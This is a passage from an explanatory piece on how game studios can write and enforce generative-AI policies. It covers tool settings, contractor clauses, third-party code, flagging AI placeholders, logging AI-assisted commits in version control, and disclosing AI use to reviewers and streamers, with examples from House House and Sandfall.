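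The studio has to choose its autocomplete settings as well as its principles on AI. It could turn off AI suggestions and keep the older kind of autocomplete, which completes names already in the program. Someone then has to check the settings after updates, since software makers sometimes turn AI features on by default.

When a studio declares on an award form that its game contains no generative AI, it may also be vouching for a composer, a translator and the company that adapted the game for a console, any of whom may define AI differently. Contractors therefore need to know the studio's rules before they start work. The contract should name the uses of AI that the studio forbids and require the contractor to report any others. A strict clause may raise the price if the contractor had been relying on AI tools.

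The studio has much less control over third-party code. 林 mentions reports that Epic plans to bring vibe coding into the development of its next Unreal Engine, and small customers can't inspect or veto that. House House sensibly limited its statement to what the studio itself had done. It could go a little further by listing the plug-ins in a game and asking their makers whether they used AI, though it would have to trust their answers.

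A studio that permits AI placeholders should make them hard to miss. It could start every such file's name with the same word and have the program that assembles the finished game stop whenever it finds one. That might have caught the textures that Sandfall's checks missed in *Expedition 33*. A studio hoping to enter the Indie Game Awards has to ban generated placeholders from the first day, because using them counts even if they are later deleted.

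Records would have helped House House most in November. Programmers usually keep code in a version control system, which stores a short note with each change. If everyone writes "AI-assisted" in the note when a chatbot contributed, the studio can find those changes years later and count the lines. Questions that led to no code need a separate log of the date, tool, problem and result. If a team asked 300 questions and spent a minute recording each, the log would take five hours. House House could then have published a count along with its estimate of "well under 0.1%", and said how often it had used chatbots for research.

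Finally, the policy has to specify whom the studio will tell, and when. Steam's form does not clearly cover code, so a studio that relies on it may never tell its buyers. The studio could post a short statement on its website on release day and send the same text to its publisher, reviewers and any streamer who receives a free copy. Some reviewers and streamers would decline to cover the game, but they could make that choice before promoting it. Streamers with no-AI policies said they had lost that choice with *Big Walk*.
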